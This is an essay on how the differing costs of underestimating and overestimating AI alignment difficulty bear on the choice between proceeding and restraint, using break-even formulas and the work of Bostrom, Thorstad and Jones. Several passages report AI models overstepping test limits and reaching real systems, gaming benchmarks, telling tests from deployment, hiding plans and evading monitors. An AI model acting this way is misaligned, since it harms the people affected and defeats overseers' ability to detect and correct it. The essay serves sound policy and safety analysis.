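# Asymmetric costs of misjudging how hard AI alignment is

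## The two errors and the decision they bear on

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is very capable. Alignment difficulty is how much work, and of what kind, developers must do before they can safely deploy such a system. Some researchers think present methods nearly suffice, while others think no method ever will. Companies and governments have to decide how fast to build and release AI while researchers still disagree. They can underestimate the difficulty and move too fast, or overestimate it and move too slowly. These two errors do different amounts of harm, which affects how much caution is justified.

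### Why nobody knows how hard alignment is

Developers build a modern AI system by training a large neural network on text and then on feedback about its output, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then test the result. Mostly it does roughly what they wanted, but an incident from 2026 was an exception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

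People can still disagree about what such a case is evidence of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three similar ones to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints, which includes an earlier letter to the US Congress that Anthropic later walked back. In that letter, the company blamed a misconfigured test set-up for incidents of this kind and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. Better operational practices would fix most of the problem if the letter was right, but some of it comes from what training produced if the later account is right.

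The larger worry is about AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People overseeing an AI system more competent than any human expert would be in the novice's position, and they might not notice in time if the system's goals conflicted with theirs.

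Nobody can yet experiment on systems that far ahead of their overseers, and results from weaker models may not carry over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, with no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. A system that has only learned to pass the tests can get the same score as an aligned one.

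### Scenarios and levels

In *Core views*, Anthropic divides the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient, catastrophic safety failures are very unlikely, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, and a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control or dictate values to a system broadly more capable than its makers, so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

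The most pessimistic worlds may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so Anthropic concludes that developers should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. This rule risks overestimating the difficulty of alignment rather than underestimating it. But Anthropic also warns in the same document that vital research would slow dramatically if excessive caution kept safety-minded researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier.

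*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that builds on remarks by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, offers a finer scale. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's situation as a whole. At level 2 the technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. At level 6 it is advanced interpretability, in which overseers examine the network's internal processes and penalise those that seem to be associated with deception. At level 9 researchers need a fundamentally new paradigm to replace deep learning, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

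The scale is ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may be far larger than the step from 2 to 3. It also has two thresholds. Past level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, on the assumption that a strategically aware system with perfect human ratings has probably learned to model its raters instead of the intended goal. Past level 7, capability jumps so suddenly that earlier techniques become obsolete and experiments on the dangerous system are no longer safe.

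How hard the problem looks also depends on what counts as solving it. *Ten Levels* distinguishes a technique that keeps working however intelligent the system becomes from one that only has to align a system able to reduce the remaining risk, for instance by doing alignment research itself. It cites the alignment researcher Jan Leike and colleagues for the view that no indefinitely scalable technique is known and that none may be needed. Two researchers could therefore agree about how every existing model behaves and still disagree greatly about how hard alignment is.

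### The two-by-two table

Comparing the two errors requires only two cases, easy and hard. The natural dividing line is the highest level on the scale that a developer's working methods will reach by the time it deploys. If those methods reach level 3, a world at level 2 is easy for that developer and a world at level 6 is hard. Research can raise the line. More capable systems may need higher-level techniques, so a developer can also move from the easy case to the hard one without changing anything it does.

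Whether alignment is easy or hard, the choice is between proceeding and restraint. Proceeding means developing and deploying AI as if alignment were easy, and restraint means slowing, pausing or restricting it as if alignment were hard.

| | Proceeding | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is easy** | The benefits arrive early. Misuse and economic disruption remain. | **False alarm.** The benefits arrive late, and the delay prevents no alignment failure. |
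| **Alignment is hard** | **Miss.** Developers deploy systems that do not reliably do what people intend. Harm ranges from local damage to permanent loss of control. | The benefits arrive late, but researchers gain time to solve the problem or to show that they cannot. |

If alignment is easy and developers proceed, people get whatever benefits advanced AI offers, such as new medicines or cheaper goods, as soon as it is ready. Society still has to deal with people who misuse obedient AI.

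In a false alarm, people go without those benefits during the delay, and some die before the benefits come. The error is also hard to discover, because nobody deployed the system and saw it behave well. The officials who held it back can go on believing they averted a disaster.

A miss is hard to notice at first. A developer applies an insufficient technique, the system passes its tests, and customers and the developer's own staff give it more and more work. *Ten Levels* points out that such a technique still makes a system appear aligned in the short term, and often makes it more useful and easier to sell. The fault shows once the system has the ability and the opportunity to do serious damage. By then people may or may not be able to switch it off and retrain it.

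Restraint is the right decision in a hard world, but it does not remove the danger by itself. Everyone bears the losses from delay, as in a false alarm, but gains time. If researchers do not use that time, or if rivals elsewhere carry on, the danger will remain when the restraint ends. If the true difficulty is level 10, the restraint would have to be permanent.

### The probabilities that people run together

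"How likely is it that AI goes badly?" can be a question about how likely alignment is to be hard, about how likely a catastrophe is if developers proceed, or about how much of that risk restraint would remove. Arguments about AI policy often slide from one of these to another. The chance of catastrophe if developers proceed breaks down like this:

P(catastrophe if proceeding) = P(hard) × P(catastrophe if hard and proceeding) + P(easy) × P(catastrophe if easy and proceeding)

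The figures in this example are invented. Alignment has a 40% probability of being hard. If it is hard and developers proceed, catastrophe follows in only 25% of cases, because often somebody notices the problem in time or the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. If it is easy and they proceed, catastrophe follows in 1% of cases, for example through misuse. The total probability of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.106, or about 11%. A pause that cut the 25% to 15% and left the 1% unchanged would lower the total to 6.6%, a reduction of 4 percentage points.

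People who argue for this pause by citing a 40% chance that alignment is hard are using a number ten times the size of the pause's effect, which is 4 points. Arguing that alignment is "probably easy" doesn't show that 4 points is too little to justify the pause, either. That depends on the losses on each side, which determine the break-even probability, the probability of trouble at which proceeding and restraint have equal expected value.

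The gap between these quantities explains some otherwise puzzling positions. Someone who is sure that alignment is hard can consistently oppose a pause that binds only the most careful developers, since it might remove no risk or even add some. Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy can support a restriction that works well and imposes little burden. Easy alignment also would not make every danger small. As *Ten Levels* notes, the risk of people misusing aligned transformative AI does not depend on how difficult alignment was, so the easier alignment is, the larger misuse's share of the total risk.

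### Intermediate choices, and whose table it is

Decisions about AI development are rarely between full speed and a complete stop. A developer can train more slowly, release a model in stages or pause for a few weeks, and a government can go as far as a ban. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow for capability assessments, and launched it publicly on 9 July 2026. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a run of misalignment incidents.

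These measures differ in the burden they impose and the risks they reduce. A staged release takes a few extra weeks and limits the harm that outside users can do with a model, or that the model can do while they use it. It doesn't limit harm from the model's use inside the company. In its risk report, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use, at least when the cause is misalignment that is already known or that appears only in particular contexts. On that view, a staged release leaves most of the alignment risk in place, and slower training or a pause would reduce it more.

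The table also depends on who is deciding. If one laboratory holds back, its rivals can still proceed, so its restraint column describes a world in which someone else may well be proceeding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on this point to defend his company's record. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he says that a company pulls the industry towards responsible practice far more effectively if it is at the frontier. A laboratory's owners also collect much of the gain from proceeding but would bear only a very small share of the losses from a global catastrophe.

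A government can restrict every developer on its territory but none abroad, and it has to consider national security as well as its citizens' health and income. Restraint means that everybody holds back only when the whole world chooses it, and nobody can make that choice alone. An argument such as "we would all be safer if this waited" can therefore be sound for the whole world but fail as advice to one company. Companies that each have good reasons to press on can also produce a bad result for everyone.

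### The evidence in late 2026

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's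 internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, and made no redactions.

The finding is reassuring about the probability of catastrophe from those particular models. It provides little evidence about whether alignment is hard, because a misaligned system that is too weak to do great harm is safe for now whichever row of the table applies. This kind of reassurance will not last as capabilities grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave much deeper access, examines the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research itself. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

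If developers cannot be sure that a system is aligned, they can still try to catch it misbehaving. They commonly use a second AI model to monitor the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, and to block harmful actions before they take effect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved, which makes oversight more important, and reports that this oversight is getting harder. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning text shows when testers ask them to. When testers told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models had. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,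 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

Monitoring is one of the main reasons a miss need not end in catastrophe, so its decline pushes up the 25% in the worked example, whatever one believes about the 40%. Safer models may offset this effect. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. If so, misbehaviour would become rarer and overseers would catch a smaller share of it, so developers who saw fewer incidents each year would not know how much of the fall was due to better alignment.

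## The size of the losses from catastrophe and from delay

Missing a fault in an AI system leads to catastrophe only if later tests also fail to detect it, people give the system enough access to do serious harm, and attempts to correct the system fail or come too late.

### From an undetected fault to lost control

Tests can miss a fault when the model detects that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites experiments in which models distinguished testing from deployment, and others in which models exploited loopholes to score well and learned to hide their plans to do so.

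Overseers also miss things for more ordinary reasons. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but the search missed some transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, after gathering records to share with METR, the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic also failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its automatic screening for chemical and biological dangers.

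Meanwhile, people come to depend on the system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, expect growing commercial and strategic pressure to use AI in critical settings, with more ways to act on the world and wider permission to use them. AI development is one such setting. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic, including that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks, which Amodei regards as ordinary business.

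Dependence can also weaken the skills people would need to take over again. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Stix and colleagues think this process will probably end in what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger entirely. By then, switching a system off may also disable whatever depends on it, and a system with conflicting goals may try to prevent the shutdown.

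### Which losses people could recover from

Stix and colleagues rate twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity dies out.

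On this scale, the UK AISI hacking incident looks like a recoverable deviation. The people affected suffered real intrusions, but the failure was visible and the institute could act on it. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

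Humans could also lose control permanently without dying out. Stix and colleagues leave this possibility off their scale because it is so uncertain. It should still be grouped with extinction, because if AI systems held power securely and people could not take it back, finding out what had gone wrong would no longer help.

### Whether people would catch most misses in time

Arguably, few misses would get that far. A flawed system will often misbehave in small ways before it can in large ones, and each small failure gives developers a chance to retrain it or restrict its access. Anthropic's four incidents are consistent with this. After finding the last of them, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026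 that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. If that is right, developers can still make mistakes and learn from them.

In its August risk report, Anthropic says that when its own staff are using the models, it expects safeguards to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that is already known or appears only in particular contexts. It extends this expectation to irreversible threats. It is less confident about misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It calls successful mitigation in that case only "somewhat likely" and relies more on such misalignment being very unlikely.

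Developers can learn least from small failures when misalignment is pervasive and they don't know about it. A system that concealed its aims until it could act on them would give them few failures to learn from. Several safeguards may not help much either if one ability defeats them all. Suppose, for illustration, that tests, automatic monitoring and human review each catch 70% of dangerous faults. If the three fail independently, 2.7% of these faults get past all of them, but if all three miss the same faults, 30% do.

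Someone also has to act on what they find. Mowshowitz's list also includes Anthropic's revised safety policy, which drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Waiting until after release to address those risks would be too late.

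The record so far is fairly good evidence that people can catch and fix the failures of today's systems, but the worst losses would come from systems that can outwit their overseers.

### What delay costs if AI would have gone well

The largest loss from a false alarm is probably deaths that better medicine could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, or 62 million a year.

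Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. His main calculations assume it would cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a population of 8.2 billion would have roughly 16,000 deaths a day, so AI would prevent about nine in ten of today's deaths. He also considers a case in which AI fails to stop ageing and adds only 20 years to the average life.

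Nine-tenths is best read as an upper limit, since it depends on a treatment for ageing that nobody has. The share would be much smaller in the first years after deployment. Researchers would have to test new treatments on patients, factories would have to make them, and health systems that already fail to deliver cheap existing drugs would have to distribute them. People would also keep existing AI under restraint, and it can do some of this work.

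Slow delivery of new treatments, however, postpones the loss from delay without reducing it. If a ten-year delay moves the whole schedule of treatments back by ten years, the total loss is the number of deaths those treatments would prevent in ten years of full use. The loss is smaller if ordinary medical research or existing AI would have produced some of the same treatments anyway.

Delay also slows economic growth, and people who would have escaped poverty stay poor for longer. The *International AI Safety Report* reports productivity gains from AI of 15–30% in most workplace experiments, and stronger systems might add far more. But the poorest may benefit last. The share of people using AI ranges from over 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many lower-income economies, and one estimate in the report is that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced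 economies as in low-income countries.

A false alarm also causes irrecoverable losses, because a delayed technology cannot help people who die before it arrives.

### The same losses on two standards of value

How the losses from catastrophe and delay compare depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view, as Bostrom (2026) uses the term, counts only people who already exist. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future.

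In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad retells an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how much these standards differ. One war kills 99% of humanity, and another kills everyone. On the person-affecting view, the second war is only slightly worse, because it kills the remaining 1%. On the impersonal view, it is many times worse, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

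For people alive today, the exchange between risk and delay is simple to calculate. One percentage point of extinction risk for 8.2 billion people is 82 million expected deaths. At 170,000 a day, that is about 482 days of deaths from all causes. If AI would have prevented every death from its first day, a delay of 482 days would cost as many lives as a one-point cut in extinction risk would save. If it would have prevented only some of them, the delay could be longer:

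| Share of deaths the delayed AI would prevent | Delay that costs as many lives as one point of extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 482 days (1.3 years) |
| 50% | 965 days (2.6 years) |
| 25% | 1,929 days (5.3 years) |
| 10% | 4,824 days (13.2 years) |

A pause that cut the risk by 4 percentage points would be worth a delay four times as long, or more than five years even in the top row.

The table counts every death equally, though most people who die on an ordinary day are old and an extinction would also kill the young. Counting years of life instead can change the answer. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If AI would add 20 years to every life, including those of people about to die, someone who dies during the delay loses 20 years, while an average victim of extinction loses 60. One percentage point of extinction risk then equals the loss from about 1,450 days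 of delay, or four years, instead of 482 days. If AI would instead give everybody some 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's main case, a person's present age hardly matters and the figure returns to roughly 482 days.

On this view, the more AI could do for people now alive, the less delay they should accept for each point of risk that the delay removes. Bostrom compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. But a single patient cannot represent all of humanity, because people have reason to want different things. An 80-year-old with cancer will probably die during a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old will almost certainly outlive it.

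### Astronomical waste

On the impersonal view, the numbers are far larger. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could live if civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and more than 10¹³ potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling these stars. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

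Despite these losses from delay, Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically affect the timing by years or decades. If civilisation could flourish at a steady level for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would forgo 1% of the total, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore says that reducing the risk by one point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. On the same arithmetic, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would offset the loss from a ten-year delay, provided that the delay does end.

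The reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that the term strictly means the cost of delay, but many writers use it for the much larger cost of extinction.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who counts all possible future people should always put safety ahead of speed, while someone who counts only existing people has to weigh their risk of dying in a catastrophe against their risk of dying of old age during a delay.

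### Thorstad's objection

The 10-million-year figure assumes that humanity, having survived AI, goes on surviving. Thorstad questions this without disputing that future people count. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, because humanity will probably not last long. If r is the risk per century and v is the value of a century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv. Removing the risk therefore adds only one century's value, since people would still be exposed to catastrophe in the next century. A cut of one percentage point adds 0.01v/r, which at a 20% risk is 0.05v, or five years of human existence.

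Making later centuries more valuable adds little to the value of reducing risk while the risk stays high. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the same reduction is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century.

The value of safety becomes astronomical only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose again that people reduce this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.01% a century, the reduction is worth 160 centuries. If the later risk is 1% a century, it is worth only 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the reduction is worth about a tenth of a century at either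 later risk, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think it is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. He considers the arguments that humanity will grow wiser and that richer societies will spend enough on safety, and finds neither strong enough. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Thorstad also doubts that settling other planets would protect people from engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

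In a footnote, however, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period. Most replies start from this omission. One commenter on Harris's summary calls AI the main reason people expect the risk to fall, while another defends the omission and says it is severely unproven that an aligned AI would fix everything. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that leaving AI out puts "a big asterisk" on the conclusion, and adds that if humanity had enough separate settlements, only a few would need to survive.

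*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that nuclear weapons expose people to some risk every year they exist, whereas superintelligence may pose most of its risk during one transition. If people survive that transition with a benign system securely in place, the system might also suppress the other dangers. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten per cent. When a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that the figure was a subjective judgement.

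The essay also objects to assuming a single known rate of risk. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. A rate of 0.01% would leave a 37% chance of surviving that long. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance of survival at about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate.

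This kind of uncertainty greatly weakens Thorstad's objection. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the expected value of the future remains enormous unless we are nearly certain that extinction risk will never fall to almost nothing. If there is even a 5% chance of a billion-year future, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is still worth about 500,000 years of human existence. At a 0.5% chance, it is worth 50,000 years. Thorstad's models show that the astronomical estimates depend on a claim about future safety that their defenders have not established, but even a small chance that the claim is true is enough for a one-point reduction in risk to outweigh the loss from pausing AI for a few years.

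The reply also makes delay more harmful on the impersonal view than *Astronomical Waste* recognizes. If aligned AI would end the dangerous period, every year without it is another year of exposure to engineered diseases, nuclear war and other threats that could end humanity first. Waiting would then add some extinction risk, so a pause is worthwhile only if it removes more risk from AI than it adds from everything else.

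## How likely trouble must be before restraint pays

The more harm comes from underestimating how hard alignment is, compared with overestimating it, the less sure people need to be that it is hard before they hold back. The harms of these two errors determine the break-even probability.

### The break-even formula

Let p be the probability that alignment is hard. M is the cost of a miss: how much worse things turn out in a hard world if developers proceed than if they hold back. F is the cost of a false alarm: how much worse things turn out in an easy world if they hold back than if they proceed. Proceeding is a mistake only in the hard world, so its expected cost is pM. Restraint is a mistake only in the easy world, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Restraint has the higher expected value when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

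p > F/(F + M)

If the loss from a miss is 99 times the loss from a false alarm, the break-even probability is 1%. If the two losses are equal, it is 50%. If the loss from a false alarm is four times the loss from a miss, people should proceed unless they are at least 80% sure that alignment is hard. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they can be measured in lives, years or money, as long as both use the same unit.

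The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. If the passengers have 40 years left on average, each would lose about 21 million minutes in a fatal crash, so the break-even risk for saving five minutes is about one in four million. The jump would have to save them nearly five months to justify a 1% risk. Häggström compares the driver to a company releasing a new AI model, though he grants that the model could do far more good than saving a few minutes.

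Some people state their break-even point as a probability of catastrophe instead of a probability that alignment is hard. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this number a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Aaronson would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below that, because AI might remove other threats to humanity. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

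### When a miss does no harm or restraint fails

M is smaller than the whole loss from a catastrophe, C, because not every miss is catastrophic and restraint does not always work. Let h be the chance that a miss ends in catastrophe, r the share of that risk that restraint removes, and D the cost of the delay, which is assumed to be the same in both worlds. Restraint then costs D for certain and avoids an expected loss of p × h × r × C. It pays when

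p > D/(hrC)

This is the same formula as before, with F = D and M = hrC − D. Any risk that restraint leaves unchanged, such as misuse of well-aligned systems, appears on both sides and cancels out.

In the invented example from the first section, 25% of misses ended in catastrophe, and a pause cut this to 15%. That makes h 25% and r 40%. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as the delay, the break-even probability is 10%. This is ten times what it would be if every miss were catastrophic and restraint always worked.

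| Misses that end in catastrophe | Share of that risk removed by restraint | Break-even if catastrophe is 100 times as bad as the delay | Break-even if it is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% | 5% |
| 25% | 100% | 4% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 10% | 40% | Restraint never pays |

The formula gives 200% in the last cell, so even certainty that alignment is hard would not justify that restraint. The required probability would be higher still for restraint that carries its own catastrophic risks.

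Weak measures can still be worthwhile, because the break-even probability depends on a measure's cost relative to the risk it removes. If a staged release removed a tenth as much risk as a pause, at a fiftieth of the cost, its break-even probability would be one-fifth as high.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

On the impersonal view, a miss can be so much worse than a false alarm that the break-even probability is close to zero. The result is very different if only people now alive count, as in the simplest model in Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence. It has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. If nobody launches it, people live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, they live another 1,400 years, and if it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

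(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The break-even formula gives the same answer. If a launch would have succeeded, never launching deprives people of 1,360 years each, while a failed launch deprives them of 40, so the break-even point is 1,360/(1,360 + 40), or about 97%. The limit is high because, on these assumptions, people now alive would gain far more years from a successful launch than they would lose from a failed one.

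The limit depends heavily on the size of that gain. If superintelligence would add just 20 years to the average life, launching raises life expectancy only when the risk is below one third.

Bostrom also allows for life to get better as well as longer. In his general condition, launching is worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit in the 20-year case rises from one third to two thirds. In the 1,400-year case it rises only from 97% to just under 99%.

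### What the 97% leaves out

The 97% figure is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even under the model's assumptions, not a risk Bostrom considers acceptable. He adds several missing considerations in later models. In a preface, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and he concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The 97% figure is so high in large part because the only alternative considered to launching now is never launching. Suppose instead that a five-year delay would remove the risk entirely. At Bostrom's death rates, about 12% of people would die during the delay, and launching immediately would be better only if the risk were below about 11%. A real delay would remove less of the risk, which would raise that threshold, but most proposals for restraint are closer to this case than to a permanent ban.

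The model also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate of 3% a year, and applying it to the choice between now and never lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. People may also value extra years less the more they already have. As Bostrom points out, few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He takes a typical measure of this reluctance from health economics. If each lifespan is treated as certain, this measure lowers the 97% to about 93% and the one third to about 26%, so discounting matters much more here than reluctance to gamble.

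Old and young people's interests also conflict, which the average doesn't show. Suppose superintelligence would give 20 more years to both an 80-year-old with 8 years left and a 20-year-old with 60. Launching raises the older person's life expectancy at any risk below 71%, but the younger person's only below 25%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed. He rejects the view that people gain little from living past about 70, which would favour the young and a longer wait. One reason is a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

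The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggests that powerful people might align AI to themselves and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure led to lives as bad as 40 ordinary years are good, the limit in the 20-year case would fall from one third to one fifth. But Bostrom also suggests that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive. People could then accept a higher probability of misalignment than of extinction.

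The arithmetic also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everybody dies as for the certain death of 97% of humanity. Most people would be appalled by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the gamble worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. The plan does differ from the gamble in that deliberate killing is wrong for reasons other than the number of deaths, but this also means that life expectancy alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

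### How much risk economic growth is worth

Bostrom's result comes mainly from longer lives. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with wealth instead. In his model, a planner chooses how long to run a powerful AI system to maximise expected welfare. Running it for T years multiplies each person's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Jones sets g at 10%, against the 2% typical of the United States over the past 150 years, and tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up".

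The planner keeps the system running as long as another year's growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so the planner never turns the system on. The break-even risk at today's living standards is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

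If the yearly risk is 1%, the planner starts the system and must decide when to stop. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The planner runs the system for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and humanity bears a cumulative extinction risk of 33%. Economists often assume instead that each doubling adds less than the last. They measure how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, however rich people become. When γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years,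 with consumption up 57% and a cumulative risk of 4%. When γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

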